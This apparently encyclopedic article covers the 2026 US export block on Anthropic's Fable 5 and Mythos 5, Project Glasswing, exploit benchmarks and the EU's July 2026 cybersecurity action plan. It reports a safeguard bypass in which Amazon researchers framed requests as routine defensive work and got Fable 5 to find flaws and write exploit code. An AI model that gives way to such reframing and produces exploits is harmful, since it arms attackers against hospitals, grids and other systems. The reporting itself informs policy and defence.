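# The US blocks on AI models that find software vulnerabilities and the EU's July 2026 plan on cybersecurity and AI

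## What was reported in July 2026, and the background

On 7 July 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, presented a plan in Strasbourg, which the German financial news agency dpa-AFX reported on the same day. The headline of *Nach US-Blockade* (2026) translates as "After US blockade: EU to respond better to AI blocks". According to the article's opening sentence, the US government had temporarily blocked AI models that find software vulnerabilities, and Europe should now be better protected from powerful AI. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break in or cause harm. The best-known of the blocked models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the US company Anthropic. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had required a licence before any foreign national could use them, and Anthropic switched them off for all its customers until 1 July.

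The dpa-AFX headline begins with "nach" ("after"), which puts two events in order. It does not assert that one caused the other, though German and English readers often infer a cause from such wording. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* similarly states that the plan "follows" the US restrictions. For Dow Jones, Hancock (2026) instead began *EU will Risiken fortschrittlicher KI-Tools angehen* with the risks of advanced AI tools.

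The dpa-AFX report combines the worry that somebody might use a powerful model to attack European hospitals or power grids with the worry that Europe might lose access to a powerful model it relies on to defend them. The headline is about losing access, while the opening sentence is mostly about attacks. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both in its twelve pages, but only one sentence addresses what the EU should do when a provider or a foreign authority withdraws a model, and it is part of a promise of later guidance. The Commission left that sentence out of its press release. The headline is accurate, but a reader who saw only the headline would expect the plan to say much more about losing access.

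### The main dates

- **April 2026:** Anthropic gives a restricted circle of organisations access to its model Mythos.
- **21 April:** CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's own institutions, warns that AI is changing the economics of finding vulnerabilities and urges defenders to adapt.
- **3 June:** The Commission presents its Tech Sovereignty Package, which is meant to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology.
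- **12 June:** The US Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **14 June:** The Commission announces that it is assessing the practical effects on European users.
- **15 June:** Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, insists that Europe is no security risk to its partners, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) records.
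- **1 July:** Access to both models returns after the Commerce Department lifts its controls.
- **7 July:** The Commission presents the Action Plan.

The Record also counts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 among the restricted models. That case came after the June order and differed because OpenAI itself limited the release, at the US government's request. The Commission's plan draws on the CERT-EU warning and the Tech Sovereignty Package, both of which predate the order. This is one reason to read "after" as describing only timing until there is better evidence of a cause.

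### How a model finds a flaw, and who gains from it

Most vulnerabilities occur where a programmer assumed something that may not be true. A language model trained on large amounts of code can read a program and flag places where this seems to have happened, but many of the flags are wrong. To find the real flaws, security researchers let the model test a copy of the program on an isolated computer. The model runs the program with unusual input and uses the output or error message to choose its next attempt. It stops when the program does something it should not do, and a person can then repeat the test to confirm the flaw. Human specialists work in much the same way, but a model costs less and can work around the clock on thousands of programs.

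In an invented example, a town library lets its readers look up their loans on a website. The program checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the loan record on the screen belongs to that visitor, because the programmer assumed that people would open only their own. A model that goes through the code can point out the missing check, and a trial with two made-up readers on a test copy confirms that one reader can open the other's record.

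If the library's software supplier ran the model, it would add the check and send out a patch, which is corrected code that replaces the faulty code. A thief who ran it would write an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and collect the address of every reader in town. Both do the same work with the same tool until they find the vulnerability, and a request to find it looks the same from either of them, so it is very hard to build a model that helps only defenders.

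The supplier also has more left to do than the thief. Suppose both learn of the flaw on the same day. The supplier needs ten days to write and test the patch, and the library, which has one part-time technician, installs it thirty days later. A thief who needs thirty days to build an exploit then has ten days to use it before the patch is installed. If a model cuts the thief's thirty days to one, the thief has thirty-nine. If a model also cuts the supplier's ten days to one, the thief still has thirty, because the technician works no faster.

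The European Commission argues similarly in the plan that disclosing flaws and releasing fixes is not enough, because "the greater challenge lies in applying them". It adds that AI is improving faster at finding flaws than at repairing them, which for now favours attackers. There is also a large backlog of old flaws. The Commission cites a 2026 report by the security company Black Duck, which found that about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure industries contain a high-risk or critical vulnerability. The plan's footnote gives figures of 80% to 89% for individual sectors, so 80% is, if anything, low. Without more people to make repairs, a better flaw-finding model would mainly add to a defender's backlog.

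How fast attackers can now move is less certain than the speeches suggest. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*, Virkkunen said that advanced AI can create exploits "in just minutes or hours" at a fraction of the cost of human experts, but she cited no test to support those times. She compared this with the price of a major vulnerability on the grey market, the semi-legal trade in flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, which she put at more than 1 million euros. The comparison is loose because a grey-market price reflects how rare and useful a flaw is, as well as the labour of finding it.

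But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In June, American security agencies said Mythos had needed only a few hours to find exploitable vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*. The Commission also cites controlled tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In these tests, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models can finish without help has been doubling over months rather than years.

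### What kind of models the US blocked

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were general-purpose models, which customers could use for writing, research, programming and much else, and they were also unusually good at finding software flaws. The dpa-AFX phrase "AI models for uncovering software vulnerabilities" could suggest a specialised security product, like a virus scanner. The German broadcaster DW called them Anthropic's "top AI software" and mentioned their skill with vulnerabilities separately. Three weeks earlier, dpa-AFX's *US-Sperre für KI-Software löst Sorgen in Digitalbranche aus* (2026) had described the block more broadly, as one on high-performance AI software. According to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier also spoke of a new generation of highly capable models when he commented on the cut-off in June, and named cyber defence as one of their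 benefits.

Blocking a general-purpose model affects anyone who has built it into their work, including people who have never looked for a software flaw, while blocking a security scanner would mainly affect security teams. Anthropic also could not easily have removed the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and sold the rest, because writing and correcting programs takes much of the same ability as finding their flaws.

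Models at this level are called frontier models, meaning the most capable ones available or in development at a given time. The Commission's plan uses the definition from its proposed law on cloud computing and AI, which describes them as models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and that approach, match or exceed the state of the art. As the state of the art advances, a model that meets this definition may no longer do so a year later.

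Providers limit what people can do with such a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent, for instance by presenting an attack as a classroom exercise. Possible bypasses were part of the US government's case for the June order, according to the consultancy APCO's *AI Access as a Geopolitical Risk* (2026). A provider that does not trust its safeguards can also use structured access, which means releasing a model only to selected organisations on set conditions, as Anthropic first did with Mythos.

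Neither method works well on an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and anyone with powerful enough hardware can download them and run the model. No provider or government can then switch off the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. The European Commission, which mostly calls these models "open source", expects them to keep closing the gap with the most advanced models and to put today's best capabilities within reach of criminals. It also advises European organisations to start using them now to look for flaws in their own systems. The two positions are consistent, because defenders gain nothing by waiting if attackers will get the models anyway.

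### What the Action Plan is

The Action Plan is legally a communication, a document in which the Commission sets out its views and intentions to the other EU institutions. The Commission sent it to the European Parliament, the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and two advisory committees. Unlike regulations, directives and decisions, which the EU treaties make binding, a communication creates no duties for companies or member states. Tar (2026) reported on the day, in *EU cybersecurity, AI action plan focuses on implementation, not new legislation*, that Virkkunen had also ruled out a new law to accompany the plan.

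The binding rules come from existing EU laws. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in 18 critical sectors to manage their cybersecurity risks, and the Commission uses the plan to press member states that have been slow to put it into national law. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyber misuse. The Commission can enforce that duty from 2 August 2026, less than a month after the plan. Its powers include fining providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and, as a last resort, requesting that a provider withdraw its model from the market.

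The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes evaluation before a model enters the EU market as a plain requirement of the AI Act, but the law is less clear than that. Bertuzzi noted that technology companies dispute that the rules apply before launch, and the leading American laboratories have preferred to have their models tested by the UK institute, which has no power to regulate them.

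The plan has three pillars and nine key actions. The first pillar aims to make frontier AI safe and available in Europe. The Commission will support an EU capacity for evaluating AI models (due in 2027) and write the Blueprint, its guidance on access to models with advanced cyber skills. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will set up a secure platform for testing such models in security work. The second pillar covers preparing for attacks. ENISA will publish advice on AI-powered threats and on the safe use of AI in defence. EU bodies, governments and industry will overhaul how they handle vulnerability reports. ENISA will also pilot a campaign that pairs important open-source projects with sponsors who help maintain and repair them. The third pillar aims to build European capabilities through a "Grand Challenge" to develop AI that assists with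 repairs, computing time for cyber defence at the EU's AI Factories, and training modules for security staff. Five of the nine actions are due in the last quarter of 2026: the Blueprint, the testing platform, the open-source pilot, the Grand Challenge and the training. Only the offer of computing time has no date.

Bertuzzi judged that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with US companies. That describes the plan's legal weight fairly, but it understates what the Commission and ENISA can do themselves, because a testing platform or a repair campaign needs money and staff more than it needs a law. The lack of legal force matters most where the plan depends on outsiders, because US companies and the US Commerce Department can ignore European guidance on who should get access to the companies' models.

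## Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and Europe's wait for access

European ministers were asking for access to Mythos weeks before the US government restricted it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Only organisations that Anthropic chose could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. No government had ordered Anthropic to limit access. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not get a Mythos model until September.

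### The first users

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, all American: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name. The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems, and the wider group could also scan open-source software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

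### What the model could do

Anthropic's security researchers gave Mythos little more than a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes many copies of the model working in parallel on different files of a program, starting with those it had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy checked each report and discarded flaws that were real but trivial.

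One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked where a reported stretch ended but not where it began. An attacker could report a starting point about two billion positions away, far enough that the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare positions gave the wrong sign. OpenBSD then treated the stretch as starting both before the gap and after everything received so far. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. All thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

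Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits than its ability to find flaws. Anthropic's researchers had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, to write exploits for vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page code. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. In another test, they ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6's highest result was level three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

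Those are Anthropic's own tests, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large improvement. It uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts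 and completed a second simulation that no model had solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts.

Two academic benchmarks released in May tested only exploit writing, by giving the model a known flaw and asking for an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. For 21 of them, Mythos Preview wrote exploits that could run any code the attacker chose. No other model did this for any of the flaws with the same tools. The second benchmark has 898 flaws and a two-hour limit. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Opus 4.6 solved 15. The testers switched off standard defences for this comparison. Switching them on cut success rates substantially, but not to zero.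 Anthropic ran the Mythos trials on both benchmarks, but the academics who built ExploitBench checked the transcripts.

The evidence for Mythos Preview's advantage is weaker for finding unknown flaws, the skill defenders need most, than for exploiting flaws. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploits, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. But in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI is much less sure about discovery. Partners reported far more vulnerabilities after April, but they were also spending far more to find them, partly with Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited download tool that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability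 and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

That advantage matters because people have to check the reports. In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities found by its partners. In its own scan of open-source software, the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some had asked the company to slow down. The Commission's plan later described the same shortage of repair work.

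### Caution or commerce

Anthropic argues that giving the model first to those who maintain the most widely used software lets them fix that software before others have the same tool. Carlini and colleagues expect that defenders will eventually gain more than attackers from such models, as happened with fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it breaks. Until then, attackers could have the advantage if laboratories release models carelessly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many competitors would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted the reasoning on launch day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

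According to Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the restrictions. Anthropic's partners also had a shorter head start than it seemed. By 30 April, as Willison (2026) noted, AISI had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos. Epoch AI later explained that the comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the partners had. Still, a public model close to that early version had been out for weeks without a catastrophe, and by 1 June Reuters, in *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026), was describing the early fears as apparently overstated.

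Some observers suspected that the limited release was a sales campaign. In *Securing Software*, the German technology site heise said opinion was divided over whether it was clever publicity before Anthropic's planned share sale or the best way to prepare for a security disaster. The European Conservative's *EU Locked Out of AI That Could Stop Cyber Attacks* reported that some unnamed people in Brussels saw a commercial strategy. Anthropic's posts about the programme do not address this suspicion. In them, the company says it limited the release because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model, and that it would release one generally once it had such safeguards.

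The company's conduct mostly fits that explanation. By June it was offering Fable 5, which Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes as the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions. Holding back also gave a competitor a commercial opening. Payment Expert (2026) reported that George Osborne, who runs the OpenAI for Countries programme, wrote to the European Commission after Anthropic restricted access. The tests showed that the danger was real, but neither they nor the company's conduct rules out a commercial motive, because a real danger can also be good advertising.

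### Who in Europe was left out

Britain fared better than the EU. AISI tested the model around its launch, and on 16 April an Anthropic executive promised UK financial institutions access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). It is unclear whether the banks got access, because the Bank of England would not comment in May.

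Eurozone banks heard a similar promise on 21 April, when unnamed sources said access would come within days or weeks, after security checks, according to The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). They were still waiting on 8 May, a source told S&P Global, while Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon had joined JPMorganChase in having access. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get in but thought it "right that access is limited for now", according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

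Europeans did get some benefit from Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing it, and those fixes protect Firefox users in Europe too. But the work of Glasswing's partners could not help with software that a European bank or hospital had written for itself. Those organizations could use weaker public models, which in Epoch AI's view would already find many of the flaws, but they would have to sort through more false alarms and pay for the search without Anthropic's credits.

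### What Europe asked for in May

The euro area's finance ministers discussed Mythos on 4 May. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, wanted European companies to have access to protect themselves, and proposed using the AI Act and other legislation in response. The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) reported that officials complained of having to judge the risk from rumours. The EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said afterwards that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's abilities and risks. The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026) reported that he wanted European companies to be able to test their defences against it. The European Conservative reported that Europe had received only technical documents.

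Two days later the European Parliament's internal market committee debated the model. Anthropic did not attend, citing short notice. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that members had quite different worries. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, doubted that the EU had the money and skills to build its own models. Leila Chaibi, of The Left, expected open models with similar abilities within six to twelve months, possibly from China, and thought EU law was not ready for them. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, blamed old software that organisations had never replaced and asked for guidance on getting rid of it. Old software is the only one of these concerns that Europe could act on without Anthropic's permission or a large new industry.

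The Commission's officials answered that the existing rules would be enough if governments and companies applied them properly. Lucilla Sioli, the head of its AI Office, pointed out that from 2 August the Commission could request information from providers and access models to evaluate them. That power would let the Commission inspect a model for risks, but it would not give a Spanish bank the right to use one.

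Thirty members from six political groups also wrote to Virkkunen in May asking that ENISA get access. When the full Parliament debated cybersecurity on 19 May, the centre-right, Social Democrat, liberal and Left groups called for a dedicated European strategy, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member speaking for the Greens, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Groothuis said Europe had a few months at most to build its own systems, and proposed turning ENISA into a task force for AI cybersecurity with a certification scheme for security tools. Others wanted more money for European companies such as the French developer Mistral AI. Diego Solier, from the conservative ECR group, argued that regulation was not what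 Europe needed, according to The European Conservative's *Europe's Cyber Wake-Up*.

Virkkunen agreed that the new models made sophisticated attacks easier, but insisted that the EU already had the laws it needed. She promised to present a list of actions on AI and cybersecurity in the coming weeks. This promise is relevant to the origins of the July plan because she made it more than three weeks before the US order of 12 June.

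### Whether Washington held access back

An administration official told Bloomberg on 29 April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos, Lowenkron and Anderson reported. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, gives the figure as 120. The figures agree if 120 includes the approximately 50 organisations that already had access. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, US officials worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use of Mythos. This concern is different from a fear of foreign hackers and would apply equally to US and German companies.

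The objection may have delayed European banks' access, but this is unproven because no public list identifies the 70. The timing is consistent with it, since the sources who expected access within weeks spoke eight days before the White House's position became public. But Anthropic's security checks could equally explain the delay.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would give about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, over twice the number that White House officials had opposed. It said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but did not say whether the government had withdrawn its objection. The new members covered power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before it could start. Anthropic again declined to name them, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos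 Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, which heise cites, that they included NATO, the payments network Swift, and institutions in Germany and Switzerland.

### How ENISA got in

Commission officials flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could be the first EU agency to join Project Glasswing, according to Volpicelli's *Anthropic to give Mythos to first EU body ahead of wider release*. Before ENISA could use the model, the EU had to set up a secure way of handling it, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained, and the two sides argued for months over what the access would cover.

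The US order interrupted the talks after two weeks because it covered Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic had released on 9 June. When the model became available again, approved American organisations got access first. US government actions can therefore explain part of the delay after 12 June, but not the two months before it, when Anthropic decided whom to invite.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine reported that the agency may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which safeguards were active in ENISA's copy, although a model performs very differently if it refuses many security requests. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the five-month wait with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA had within about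 a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, since no export order restricted OpenAI that week. But Newman (2026) points out in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had also received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The Commission has not said whether political pressure or the evaluation powers it gained on 2 August helped secure the agreement. Anthropic made its offer before those powers took effect, which suggests they were not decisive at the start, though they may have sped up the talks.

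By then Mythos Preview's lead over public models had mostly disappeared, and OpenAI claimed that Astra had overtaken Anthropic's models. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. It also began moving Glasswing's members into the programme.

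## The US order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but a few hours later Anthropic cut off Americans as well because it could not tell which of its users were foreign. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days by then.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has many more safeguards and was meant for general use. Only a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that, less than three months after holding back Mythos Preview, the company judged its safeguards good enough for a public release.

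Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop the model from answering if a request looks harmful. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only this innocent material and not the dangerous abilities. As a result, Fable 5 refused a good deal of ordinary security work, which security professionals joked about on launch day, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

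Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. At the launch, Anthropic said it did not think any developer could prevent every narrower bypass.

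A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the release several times beforehand and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic later claimed that the government had explicitly approved the release, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported.

But parts of the government already wanted export controls, which restrict giving technology to foreign countries or foreign persons without a licence. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to get Mythos. They then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Some reports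 identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. White House officials told Axios that they first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this case. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without any such threat.

### How the bypass reached the White House

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, made the report that set off the order. Its researchers tested Fable 5 shortly after the launch and got it to identify software flaws that it should have declined to look for, essentially by presenting the task as routine defensive work. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government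 had asked for feedback on the model.

Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested that he speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because an attack using it could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

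### From the first call to the shutdown

The administration and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of Friday morning. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former head of AI policy, wrote on X that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says it first heard of a national security threat at 1 p.m. Washington time, when officials called and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials discussed a bypass in the morning but didn't call it a national security threat until the afternoon.

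Anthropic missed the 90-minute deadline. Amodei argued in several calls that Amazon had found a narrow gap and had not defeated the safeguards as a whole, and Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision. At 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter took effect immediately, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The 90-minute deadline was part of the earlier demand, though Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* attributes it to the letter.

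That afternoon, officials had demanded by phone that Anthropic take the models down for everybody, and the company had declined. Lutnick's letter, which had the force of law, required a licence only for foreigners. The government got the worldwide shutdown it had asked for without ordering one in writing.

### Why Americans lost access too

Under the export rules, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The term "foreign nationals", used in news reports, is therefore slightly too broad. A German with a US green card could legally have kept using Fable 5, but one on a temporary work visa could not, even in Anthropic's offices.

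Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. Many requests also reach a model through another company's software, so Anthropic may know only which company sent them, not who the individual user is. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such indirect use by foreign employees or contractors could also count as an export.

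Anthropic could in principle have closed the models and readmitted customers as they proved they were eligible. That would have taken time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach. Anthropic chose to shut everyone out, but it had no quick way under the order to keep serving Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both back by 1 July, after Commerce lifted the controls.

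### The letter and the law behind it

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not mention Amazon, a bypass or cybersecurity, but he did cite the law he was relying on.

Congress gave the Commerce Department its power over exports of civilian technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Companies can normally comment on a draft before the bureau adopts a new rule. The bureau can skip this step by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*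 explains that the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use" or with a "military-intelligence end user". The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce had never used that provision against an AI model already on the market, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The licence requirement covered taking the models out of the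 United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's usual online system, and the requirement would last until the bureau changed or withdrew it.

The part of the order about foreigners inside the United States comes from a rule on "deemed exports". If an American aircraft maker lets an Indian engineer in its Texas office study the drawings of a controlled engine, the law counts this as an export to India. The drawings never leave Texas, but the engineer now has the technology and could take it home. The rule makes sense when someone reads a drawing, but it is much less clear how it applies to someone who sends a question to an AI model and gets an answer without seeing the model itself.

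### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made the best early case for the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he found the legal framework plausible on its face, though he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The model's weights, or trained parameters, are the simplest thing to treat as controlled technology. But customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people the company might need to fix the problem.

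Rozenshtein's more promising argument is about the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 tells a foreign user how to build such software, the answer is arguably controlled technology, and the user has certainly received it. Anthropic cannot know in advance which conversations will lead to such answers, so it depends on its safeguards to stop them. If the safeguards do not work, the only sure way to prevent an illegal export is to keep foreigners off the model. This argument applies even if the weights are never transferred, but it depends on the safeguards being poor, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

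The government could also base an argument on distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If customers can copy much of a model's ability through its answers, giving them access begins to look like handing over the model.

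Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the opposing case, which rests on the word "release". Talking to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code to them. In 2016 the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user, much like a cloud customer, sends something to a distant computer and gets a result back. For a user in Berlin, the legal question is instead whether Anthropic has sent the model out of the country, but the difficulty is the same because only an answer has crossed the border.

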